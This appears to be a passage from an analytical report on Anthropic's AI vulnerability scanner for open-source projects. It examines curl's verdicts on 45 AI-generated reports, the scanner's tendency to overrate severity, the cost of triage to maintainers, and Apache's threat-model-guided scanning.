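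The ratings differed on two of Mythos Preview's earlier findings in wolfSSL. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-VV0PRKKV · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes one of them, a flaw in code that converts a certificate from one format to another. The code checked the length of one field, then copied the whole block containing that field into a space that might be too small. Claude rated the flaw high, while the security firm and wolfSSL both rated it medium. It affected only copies of wolfSSL built with a particular option, which may be why they considered it less serious.

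Anthropic's *ANT-2026-JS5D1Z2X · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes a flaw in code that decrypts messages. The code set aside 32 bytes for an identifier without checking that the identifier would fit, so an attacker could send a message with a longer one and overwrite nearby memory. Claude and the security firm both rated the flaw high, but wolfSSL rated it medium. A human review would therefore have corrected Claude's rating of the certificate flaw before wolfSSL saw it, but not its rating of this one.

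A flaw's severity, like the threat model, depends partly on facts that may not be in the code, such as how many users turn on an option. An AI model that defaults to the worst case when those facts are missing will overrate many flaws and report some ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.

These mistakes can take longer to sort out than invented flaws, even with a working reproducer. Stenberg says that assessing a report takes hours to days, that higher-quality reports take more time, and that the fix is usually quick once the team confirms the problem.

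Underrating a flaw would be more dangerous, because maintainers might leave it until last. Anthropic's May update has no figure for how often this happened. Reviewers had examined so few of the lower-rated candidates that they would have missed most of the serious flaws among them.

### Flaws the scanner misses

A true-positive rate doesn't measure how many flaws a scanner misses. A scanner that reported one real flaw and missed fifty would score 100%.

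curl's experience with Mythos shows why this matters. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could not find any more flaws in curl and that OpenAI's scanner, Codex Security, had nothing to report either. AISLE, a competing security company, then ran its own AI system on the code. The next day, Stenberg posted the score as 0 for Mythos and 29 for AISLE. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, reports that AISLE's work led to six CVEs.

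AISLE had a commercial interest in publicising this result, but the count of 29 came from Stenberg. OSS Scanner later found vulnerabilities in curl that November. Some may have been in code that had changed since August, and Anthropic may have used a newer model or searched more thoroughly. But AISLE's six CVEs came within days of Mythos finding nothing, so Mythos's result was not good evidence that curl had no vulnerabilities.

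## What curl found in its 45 reports

The most detailed public account of using OSS Scanner comes from the curl project. On 18 November 2026, lead developer Daniel Stenberg published his team's verdicts on the first 45 vulnerability reports from Anthropic. Forty-one of the reports described a real problem in the code, but the team considered only five of the problems to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity.

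### Why curl signed up

People can run curl as a command-line tool, but most people who depend on it never see it, because programmers build its library, libcurl, into their own software. Stenberg says it grew out of a download program, about 100 lines long, that a Brazilian student posted online in 1996. It now has about 185,000 lines of C, a language prone to memory errors, and Fort puts the number of installations at more than 20 billion.

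Anthropic's models had searched this code before curl joined. A scan with Claude Mythos in May 2026 led to one confirmed vulnerability of low severity. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*, the result cast doubt on Anthropic's claims about the model, though some experts saw it more as a sign of how secure curl was. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) quoted the scan report, which described curl as one of the most heavily tested C programs in existence. By late August, Mythos could find nothing more.

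Three weeks later, on 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a serious flaw that she had found with OSS Scanner before the service was public. *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the flaw, now known as CVE-2026-92392, as a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. If curl uploaded data to a malicious server, the server could exploit the error to run its own code on the uploader's machine.

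curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October. It rated the flaw high rather than critical because a successful attack depends on many conditions that rarely occur together. An attempt would most likely just crash the program.

Stenberg's praise, which Anthropic quoted at the launch, was almost certainly about this flaw. In the quote he calls it one of the worst reported in curl in the last few years, and in his October post he uses nearly the same words and credits the same scanner. He explained in his newsletter, *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, that the flaw also persuaded him to enrol. Another curl maintainer, Max Dymond, submitted the application at the end of October, and Anthropic quickly accepted it.

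Tong's report was quite different from what enrolled projects receive. A person sent it, and it covered a single serious flaw and included a complete environment for reproducing the attack. Stenberg called the report and the reproducer "awesome". His praise is good evidence that the scanner can find a serious flaw in heavily tested code, but we can't infer much from it about the average report.

### The verdicts

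The team set aside the 23 ordinary bugs in the email of 5 November and assessed the 45 reported vulnerabilities, of which the scanner had rated one medium and 44 low. Stenberg gave these verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 | 11.1% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80.0% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 6.7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2.2% |

The five vulnerabilities include the one that the scanner had rated medium.

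The completely wrong report flagged curl code that was already correct. If a maintainer had accepted the proposed patch without checking it, the patch would have introduced the vulnerability that the report described.

Anthropic's dashboard counts any real bug as a true positive. By that definition, 41 of curl's 45 reports (91%) would be true positives, which is close to the dashboard's 94.2% and consistent with Anthropic's expectation that more than 90% of the scanner's findings would be correct.

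VulnCheck argued that curl's results cast doubt on Anthropic's true-positive rates. On 9 November, it counted 34 reports that curl had published, of which curl had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six and not yet assessed nine. But most of the rejected reports describe real bugs, so they don't contradict the dashboard. Anthropic had, however, described all 45 findings as security vulnerabilities in the subject line of its email, which curl's rejections do contradict.

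VulnCheck counted six confirmed vulnerabilities and Stenberg later counted five, so the curl team probably changed its mind about at least one. The 20 reports that were still unassessed or unpublished on 9 November did not increase the total.

### How the reports compare with others

Of the scanner's 45 reports, 36 (80%) described ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in 2026. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% interval for the scanner's share is about 66–89%. A larger share of the earlier reports also described real vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the scanner's reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

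Part of the difference arises because curl's team has been raising its bar for a low-severity vulnerability and now treats more far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs. At the earlier rate of 43%, about 19 of the 45 reports would have described ordinary bugs, rather than 36, so the higher bar would have to account for about 17 reports to explain the whole difference. Stenberg says the project's requirements have shifted only slightly, so the way the scanner classifies problems probably explains much of the rest.

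By then, few reports from other people were turning out to be vulnerabilities either. In the week to 21 November, curl received eight new reports and confirmed none of them, according to *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*. Stenberg also noted on a slide in his October talk that new findings tend to be less serious. It may therefore be unfair to compare reports that arrived in November with the average for the whole year.

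The scanner does better in a comparison over the same weeks. On 24 October, curl had 13 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Three weeks later, it had 18 waiting for the next release, five of them from OSS Scanner. The scanner seems to have supplied most or all of the increase, though the team may have added and removed other vulnerabilities in between.

### Bugs that no user had met

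Stenberg's main complaint is that the findings were theoretical. People usually report a bug after curl has done something they didn't expect, while an AI model looks for anything the code could do wrong, so many of the problems it finds have never affected anyone and probably never will.

*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), the post that announced curl's new reporting policy, gives examples from AI reports in general. libcurl has many options, and models try strange combinations that no real program is likely to use. Other findings involve a failure that happens every time, so a programmer who used libcurl that way would notice immediately.

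A flaw can be dangerous even if no user has ever met it, because attackers deliberately create situations that ordinary users don't. Few users would have come across the use-after-free by accident, but it was serious because a hostile server could cause the unusual events that triggered it. When a flaw depends instead on an unusual combination of options, the programmer using libcurl normally chooses those options, and an attacker has no way to set them.

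A vulnerability takes the curl team much more work than an ordinary bug, even if the fix is identical. For each confirmed vulnerability, the team requests a CVE number and writes an advisory that lists the affected versions. It also adds the fix to three older versions of curl that it keeps secure. For the December release, the team had to adapt 43 patches to do this, according to *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*. Companies that use curl then have to decide whether the CVE affects them.

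The curl team considered dismissing all low-severity vulnerabilities but decided that it couldn't. The CVE program has an appeals process, so if curl refused to assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability, someone else would. Stenberg instead plans to be stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

He still sees some value in the theoretical bugs, because fixing a problem that nobody has run into yet prevents anyone from running into it later.

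### How the team handled the load

In September 2025, curl's seven-member security team was receiving three or four security reports a week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). At that rate, 45 reports would have taken 11 to 15 weeks to arrive. By July 2026, the load was so heavy that the project refused all vulnerability reports for a month, which Stenberg called the "curl summer of bliss". For several days in October, about ten reports arrived each day, so the scanner's 45 equaled less than five days of reports at that pace.

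Because of the October surge, the team began handling minor vulnerabilities in public on 26 October. Only flaws of high or critical severity stay private. Stenberg wrote that over the previous few years, the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below high, so the change affects most reports.

He did not expect handling reports in public to reduce the work per report, but he hoped more people would share it. Many researchers already use AI after each release to check whether curl's fixes are incomplete, and the team would like them to do so before the release.

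Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explains what happens to a report in the public tracker:

1. A maintainer labels it for assessment, and anyone can comment.
2. The team decides whether it describes a vulnerability and, if so, how severe it is. Anyone with a convincing argument can ask the team to reconsider.
3. The team adds a fix to the code as soon as it has one that works.
4. If the report described a vulnerability, curl publishes the CVE and the advisory on the day it releases a version with the fix.

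Between the first and last steps, attackers can read about a flaw that most users still have. The scanner's reports arrived on 5 November and the next release was due on 9 December, so the five vulnerabilities could have been public for up to 34 days. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time, so the team keeps the more serious flaws private.

Someone could also publish a serious flaw because they think it is minor. Stenberg considers this unlikely because researchers almost never understate a problem. The first batch from OSS Scanner fits his view, since curl's team didn't raise any of the scanner's 45 severity ratings. The team kept four, lowered one from medium to low and decided the other 40 reports didn't describe vulnerabilities.

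#### Long reports by email

OSS Scanner delivers its findings in a way that curl asks other reporters to avoid. Curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says the project can't handle reports sent by email because it loses track of them. The policy also asks people to explain problems briefly in their own words instead of pasting long AI-generated text.

Stenberg thought human reporters were still much better than the scanner at keeping reports short. In his October post on AI reports, he recommended that a person write a short opening paragraph before the full report. Anthropic could probably get some of the same benefit by having the model start each report with a two-sentence summary.

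#### Time and fixes

By 14 November, nine days after the email, the team had finished assessing nearly all of the reports. Stenberg doesn't say how many hours this took. Even at three hours each, near the low end of his usual estimate, the 45 reports would have taken 135 hours, or 27 hours per confirmed vulnerability.

Although people had to write most of the fixes, the team dealt with about 30 of the 41 real problems in less than two weeks, leaving 11 that still needed attention on 18 November.

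By 21 November, curl had accepted code from more than 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year. The public tracker probably helped, because newcomers can now find many more open problems to work on. Some submit fixes, often written with the help of AI. Stenberg now spends more time reviewing their work, but he thinks the growth is good for the project.

### Whether curl will stay

Stenberg ended his November account by saying the findings were so trivial that curl could reasonably reconsider taking part "if this keeps up".

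A second batch of 25 findings, all rated low, arrived in the week ending 5 December. The team postponed work on them until after the release on 9 December. If the team confirms the same share as in the first batch, about three will be vulnerabilities. This batch came about a month after the first, which is an early hint of how often Anthropic rescans a widely used project.

Stenberg did not say in his 5 December newsletter whether curl would leave OSS Scanner. If it does, it may still receive the kind of finding it values most. Anthropic reported the use-after-free before curl enrolled and can still report serious flaws through its human-reviewed route. But enrolled projects don't have to wait for a reviewer, so leaving could delay the next serious report.

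### What curl's results suggest about other projects

Few projects have had as much security testing as curl. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the project's fifth external audit, carried out by AISLE, a company that had found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities over about a year. By mid-November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year from all sources. Curl had fixed many of its serious flaws after earlier searches, so a less thoroughly tested project would probably see a larger share of serious flaws among its findings.

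Heavy testing also tends to lower the share of a scanner's findings that are real, because it leaves fewer real problems to find. Suppose that OSS Scanner raises four false alarms in any program of curl's size. It reported 41 real problems in curl, so 91% of its findings were real. If it reported 200 real problems in another program of that size, the share would be 98%. False alarms may well be more common in code that is harder to understand, but curl's result gives other projects some reason for optimism.

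It is less clear whether other projects will see as many bugs mislabelled as vulnerabilities. curl may be unusual because libcurl's many options give a model more strange combinations to try, and because curl is becoming stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. The problem isn't unique to curl, since nearly all of wolfSSL's reports were valid but few became CVEs. But wolfSSL, like libcurl, is a well-tested C library for network software. A web application might have fewer odd combinations of options and more access-control flaws, which a model could find easier or harder to judge.

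Other projects, especially small ones, may not be able to work through their reports as quickly as curl did. Stenberg works on curl full time, and he has an experienced security team and hundreds of contributors. Two volunteers who received the same 45 reports would have had to assess them in their evenings.

The share of confirmed vulnerabilities is also uncertain for curl itself. The curl team confirmed five of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities, which gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 24%. The true uncertainty is larger because the reports all concern the same code. The team's verdicts on the December batch will help narrow the range.

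## Arguments for and against sending reports without human review

curl's team assessed 45 reports to confirm five minor vulnerabilities. Whether that was worth it depends partly on what would have happened if Anthropic had held the reports until someone else had checked them. The case for sending them straight away rests on four claims:

1. Claude models find flaws faster than people can check them.
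2. Other people, including attackers, can find the same flaws.
3. The reports are accurate enough, and their reproducers make them quick to check.
4. The maintainers who receive the reports have asked for them and can cope with them.

If all four claims are true, users are safer when Anthropic sends reports immediately than when it holds them for review. Anthropic has not set out the argument in these steps, but this is a fair reading of its launch post and the service's page. Each claim is at least partly true, though some hold better for severe flaws or well-staffed projects.

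### Can people keep up with the models?

In early November, about 28,000 candidates were probably still waiting for human review. Anthropic could hire more reviewers. If each check took two hours, clearing the backlog would take 56,000 hours, or a year's work for about 30 people, which a company of Anthropic's size could afford.

Keeping up with new candidates is harder. The models added more than 8,500 in October, and checking that many every month would take over 100 full-time reviewers. About 14 would have been enough at the summer's pace. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) warned in June that AI companies were finding flaws faster than anyone could triage them, and its subtitle called on the companies to "step up". The shortage of reviewers is real, but its size depends partly on how much Anthropic spends on them.

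KIberblick and VulnCheck object that OSS Scanner passes the checking on to the people who also have to write the fix, rather than removing the bottleneck. They are right that the work moves, but some of it also disappears, because maintainers have to assess a report even after a security firm has reviewed it.

Suppose a scan produces *N* reports, and a share *p* of them describe real problems. A firm needs *f* hours to review a report, and the maintainers need *m* hours to assess one. The total work is:

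- *N* × *m* hours if Anthropic sends every report directly
- *N* × *f* + *p* × *N* × *m* hours if a firm reviews them all and passes on the real ones.

A review therefore saves work overall only if *f* is less than (1 − *p*) × *m*. For curl, *p* was 41/45, so if the maintainers needed two hours per report, a review would have saved work only if the firm finished it in under 11 minutes. If the firm's clearer write-up also saved the maintainers half an hour on every real problem, the firm would have had 38 minutes to reproduce the flaw, rate it and write the report.

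By this measure, sending the reports directly was probably more efficient for curl. But this measure counts an hour of a paid reviewer's time the same as an hour of a volunteer's. If volunteers' time is scarcer, Anthropic could reasonably pay for ten hours of review to save volunteers two hours.

A review that checked only whether each problem was real would have saved curl little time, since it would have removed four of the 45 reports. The standard route saves maintainers work mostly because Anthropic sends severe findings first and spaces out its reports, so most of curl's 44 low-rated findings would probably have stayed in the queue.

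Anthropic could be just as selective without human review. If OSS Scanner had sent the curl team only findings rated medium or higher, the team would have received one report. It would have missed four minor vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs, at least for a while. Any serious flaw that had been rated low would also have stayed hidden.

### Would someone else find the same flaws?

Holding a report back does little harm if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. But Stenberg expects that other people would have found the 45 flaws in curl. Six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, doubt that limiting the strongest models to trusted users will help, because general-purpose models keep improving. Zorz (2026) summarises their argument in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*.

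But different tools don't always find the same flaws. In August, AISLE's system found six vulnerabilities in curl within days of Mythos finding none. Mythos presumably finds some flaws that other systems miss, and those might stay hidden for a long time if Anthropic didn't disclose them.

VulnCheck doubts that attackers are making much use of such flaws. By 9 November it had attributed 442 CVEs to Anthropic's work and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. One was a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let anyone read a site's database without logging in.

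Two exploited flaws out of 442 is a reassuring figure, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous it is to wait. VulnCheck's list consists of flaws with public identifiers, and Anthropic had told the maintainers about most of them. If early reports work as intended, attackers will exploit few of the flaws on such a list. The figure also leaves out flaws that attackers found and nobody has reported, and some attacks go unnoticed.

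Speed also matters much more for severe flaws. Reporting curl's low-severity findings a few months later would probably have added very little risk for its users.

### Are the reports quick to check?

Stenberg and OpenSSL's Anton Arapov seem to disagree about how long it takes to check a report. Arapov says an engineer can immediately verify a report that includes a working exploit. In his October talk, Stenberg said checking takes "hours to days per issue" and described AI reports as polished but often wrong about security.

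Both can be right, because when a reproducer only triggers a crash, the maintainers still have to work out whether an attacker could cause it in real use. Most of curl's verdicts depended on the answer.

The claim that the reports are accurate has the same weakness. If most reports describe real but ordinary bugs, they are accurate enough for a team that wants a list of bugs, but much less so for a team that wants to know what to fix urgently.

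### Does asking for reports mean a project can handle them?

OSS Scanner is voluntary, and some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings before it existed. Anthropic writes on the service's page that there is "little downside to signing up" for eligible projects, but acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed.

Maintainers know their workload better than Anthropic does, so their decision to join is some evidence that they can handle the reports. But they can want the reports and still lack time to read them. They also have to decide before they know whether the first email will contain five reports or 50.

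curl applied just after a surge of reports that had taken up most of a week of Stenberg's time. By 14 November, Stenberg was finding it a challenge to make room for developing curl alongside all the vulnerability reports, of which the scanner's were only a part.

Other well-known projects are in a similar position. In a part of his October talk called "The drowning", Stenberg illustrated the overload of security reports with a list of 28 projects, including the Linux kernel, Python, Firefox and wolfSSL. OSS Scanner is meant for large, established projects like these. If they are struggling with the reports they already get, the service may have fewer suitable users than its entry criteria suggest.

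Maintainers can pause the scans or leave the service, which limits the harm from a bad decision. Anthropic could reduce that harm further by letting projects choose how many reports they receive at a time, so maintainers wouldn't have to spread out a large batch themselves, as Stenberg did.

### Is fixing the tighter limit?

Even an accurate report protects nobody until someone fixes the flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*, Anthropic said in May that vulnerabilities had become easier to find than to fix, and that maintainers had become a major bottleneck. If a project already has more flaws than it can fix, reports sent sooner will just wait with the project instead of with Anthropic.

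The project can at least choose which flaws to fix first. This could protect users considerably if one of the flaws is serious, but the maintainers have to check the reports well enough to recognise it.

Some projects are limited more by checking reports than by fixing bugs. Stenberg says that a fix at curl is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem, so checking takes more time. For such projects, unreviewed reports add to the work that limits them most. These reports help most when a project has time for both checking and fixing.

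The capacity to fix vulnerabilities could also grow. According to Anthropic's May update, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before. Those companies have paid engineers, though. In open source, Google's AI agent CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes between April and October 2025, which helps but is a small number compared with the roughly 4,500 findings reported by Anthropic that had no patch by 2 November.

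Johnson reports that Anthropic eventually aims to automate most triage and patching. If it succeeds, much of the argument about who should check the reports will no longer matter. Until then, fixes also have to be incorporated into other software. Zorz points out that an application may contain many open-source components, each of which needs its own patch and release, in sequence.

### What a confirmed vulnerability costs

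curl's results make it possible to estimate what the checking costs. Stenberg has not published the hours, so the estimate needs an assumption. At two hours per report, which is at the low end of "hours to days", the 45 reports would have taken 90 hours. Since the team confirmed five vulnerabilities, each one cost 18 hours of checking.

The result is always nine times the checking time, because the team had to assess nine reports for every vulnerability it confirmed:

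| Time per report | Time for 45 reports | Time per confirmed vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 22.5 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 2 hours | 90 hours | 18 hours |
| 8 hours | 360 hours | 72 hours |

The 30-minute figure comes from Contrast Security, which sells software for protecting applications. Stenberg quoted its example of an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings in a company's application. At half an hour each, checking them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. That works out at about $72 an hour, so 90 hours of checking for curl would be worth about $6,500, or $1,300 per vulnerability.

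Anthropic runs the scan, but the project's maintainers have to check the unreviewed reports, which takes more work. A free scan can therefore take maintainers far more time than it saves them, and whether it is worthwhile depends mostly on what the team values.

#### If ordinary bugs are worth finding

Curl's team found 41 real problems in 90 hours, or one every 2.2 hours. Few maintainers would value them all equally, since many of these bugs have never affected anyone. But finding a bug has some value even if it isn't a security flaw.

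If the team considers an ordinary bug worth a tenth as much as a low-severity vulnerability, the 36 bugs count as 3.6 vulnerabilities, and the time spent per vulnerability or its equivalent falls from 18 hours to about 10.5. If a bug is worth half as much as a low-severity vulnerability, the time falls to about four hours.

These figures don't include the time needed to fix the bugs. A project that wants the cleanest possible code might consider that time well spent, but a project with many bugs that users have complained about would probably do better to fix those first.

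#### If one flaw is critical

A critical flaw in software as common as curl could endanger a large share of the world's computers. If one of the 45 reports had described such a flaw, finding it would have easily justified spending 90 hours, even if the other 44 had been worthless.

If the team would spend 1,000 hours to find a critical flaw before an attacker did, a batch that takes 90 hours to check is worth checking as long as the chance that it contains one is above 9%. The chance is probably well below that when the scanner has rated nearly everything in the batch low, but it could be higher for a project's first scan or for code that few people have examined.

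The same example shows how trivial reports can delay work on a serious one. If the scanner rates the critical flaw correctly, the maintainers can read that report first and confirm it in two hours. If it rates the flaw low, they have no reason to read that report early. If they work through the 45 reports in random order, it will on average be the 23rd they read, and they will confirm it after about 46 hours of work.

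A full-time team might reach the report within a week or two. Two volunteers with eight hours a week between them would need nearly six weeks on average, and more than 11 weeks if it came last. They could shorten this by skimming all the reports before checking any closely, although the reports' length slows skimming. A human reviewer might have noticed the flaw, but only after the report had waited in Anthropic's own queue, which Anthropic prioritises by the same kind of model-generated rating.

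Misrated flaws are therefore a risk on both routes. OSS Scanner sends the report to someone who knows the code and may recognise the danger from a short description. This can only make users safer if someone has time to read the report.

### How the press received the launch

Most news reports on the launch described the service without judging it. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, presented it to Engadget's general readers as a new way for projects to check for vulnerabilities. At CyberScoop, Johnson focused on the programme for critical infrastructure. He explained that OSS Scanner's reports would arrive faster but might contain inaccuracies.

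Pogorelec, writing for Help Net Security, reported the results of Anthropic's pre-launch check and the company's admission that reports could overstate severity. She also noted that maintainers would be responsible for checking the findings.

Two outlets gave the lack of human review more prominence. Kovacs (2026) used the word "unreviewed" in the summary of his SecurityWeek article, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*. The Next Web's summary of Constantin's report included the two main drawbacks of signing up, which are the lack of a human check and Anthropic's $1,000 limit on liability.

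KIberblick was the most critical of the outlets that covered the launch itself. Its headline, translated as "Anthropic shifts the triage", sums up its main complaint. It also gave Anthropic's side, pointing out that participation is voluntary and that a project with its own security team can quickly check a finding with a working exploit. The Register was instead concerned about Anthropic's terms on training data.

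Some of the companies that wrote about the service have a commercial interest in it or its field. Gooding (2026) wrote *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* for Socket, which sells tools for checking the open-source components in a company's software. Socket presents Anthropic as a customer in a case study on its website, and it has also joined Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme of Anthropic's rival OpenAI. These ties could bias the article for or against Anthropic, though they don't make it wrong.

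VulnCheck described the service as a "pivot" that Anthropic had to make because human triage did not scale. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it benefits when customers trust its count of vulnerabilities more than Anthropic's.

The launch coverage appeared within about a week of 8 October, before any enrolled project had published its results. Reporters had to rely on Anthropic's figures and on maintainers who had tried the scanner early.

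### What other maintainers think

Few maintainers have written publicly about OSS Scanner apart from the early users Anthropic quoted. As of early December, the only detailed account from an enrolled project seems to be by Stenberg, whom Anthropic also quoted. His view became less favourable after he received a full batch of reports.

The number of applications suggests that many other maintainers were interested, but applications show only what they hoped for. Some may have had no reason to write about good results, and others may have simply left after bad ones. Projects that handle reports privately may also be unable to discuss them yet.

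Stenberg has been much more enthusiastic about AISLE, which also uses AI to search curl's code. He wrote in October that curl had "nothing but positive experiences" with the company. He praised its detailed, accurate findings and the skilled people behind them. AISLE's employees have also contributed several dozen changes to curl's code.

This is some evidence that human involvement makes AI findings more useful to maintainers. Besides filtering out mistakes, people who understand a finding can answer questions about it and help write the fix. But Stenberg's praise may differ partly because AISLE searched earlier, which left fewer serious flaws for the scanner to find.

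### How the Apache Software Foundation does it

The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports hundreds of open-source projects, has used the same kind of model in a different way. Over three days in August 2026, it scanned 230 of its code repositories with Claude Mythos 5, which it accessed through Project Glasswing. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how the scans worked.

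Alpha-Omega ran Mythos scans on two Apache projects, and Apache's security team found the results specific and well reasoned. The team was also worried about the growing number of AI reports from strangers, because maintainers might not have time to read even the useful ones. The foundation decided that if such reports were going to arrive anyway, it should run the scans itself, on terms the projects had agreed to.

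Before the scans, the security team invited projects to write threat models. The committees for 75 projects, which have more than 180 repositories in total, took part. Each committee described which components mattered most, which users and inputs its project trusted, and which problems it considered out of scope. Alpha-Omega supplied a tool to help draft the models. The security team then reviewed each one and checked that it matched the code.

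The threat models guided where the scans looked and what they reported. Apache says that a scan with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than one without, because the AI did not spend effort rediscovering deliberate design decisions. Maintainers also received fewer findings that their project would consider out of scope.

#### Who does the checking

At Apache, the maintainers still decide whether a finding is a vulnerability. Sensitive findings go first to the project's private mailing list, and its committee assesses and fixes them on its own timetable. This is close to OSS Scanner's approach. Apache says that each patch has had a separate review, but it does not say that anyone outside the project confirms each finding first.

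The main difference is that Apache's people do more of their work before the scan. A firm that reviews findings has to start again with each one, while a reviewed threat model can prevent the same misunderstanding in dozens of reports. Suppose curl had spent ten hours on a threat model for the scanner. At two hours per report, avoiding five of its 36 mislabelled bugs would have made up for that time.

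OSS Scanner also accepts guidance about hostile inputs and severity. But maintainers have to provide it on their own initiative, and Anthropic has not said that a person checks the guidance against the code.

Apache also ranks the findings for maintainers, taking into account how people use the software. A severe flaw in code that nobody can reach ranks below a milder one that attackers can exploit. The aim is to avoid wasting volunteers' time. This ranking would have been less useful to curl, where nearly every finding was minor, but it could help a small project decide what to do first.

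#### Could other projects copy it?

Apache could do this despite its small income because it has a security team that serves many projects. Zorz reports that Apache took in about $2.4 million in 2024, less than 1% of the Linux Foundation's income. But Apache relied on a donation from Anthropic for the scans, and a library with two maintainers and no foundation has nobody to review its threat model.

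Anthropic could fill part of this gap by having a person review each project's threat model when the project joins OSS Scanner. Anthropic already checks by hand that applicants are core maintainers. If each review took four hours, one full-time reviewer could cover more than 400 projects a year. This would be far less work than checking every finding, and it would address the most common mistake in curl's first batch.

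There is still little evidence that Apache's method works better. The foundation reports critical vulnerabilities and few false positives, but it has not published the number of findings or how many the projects accepted. In the same post, it thanks Anthropic for donating the capacity. If the 75 committees published verdicts as curl did, readers could check whether their maintainers spent less than 18 hours on each confirmed vulnerability.
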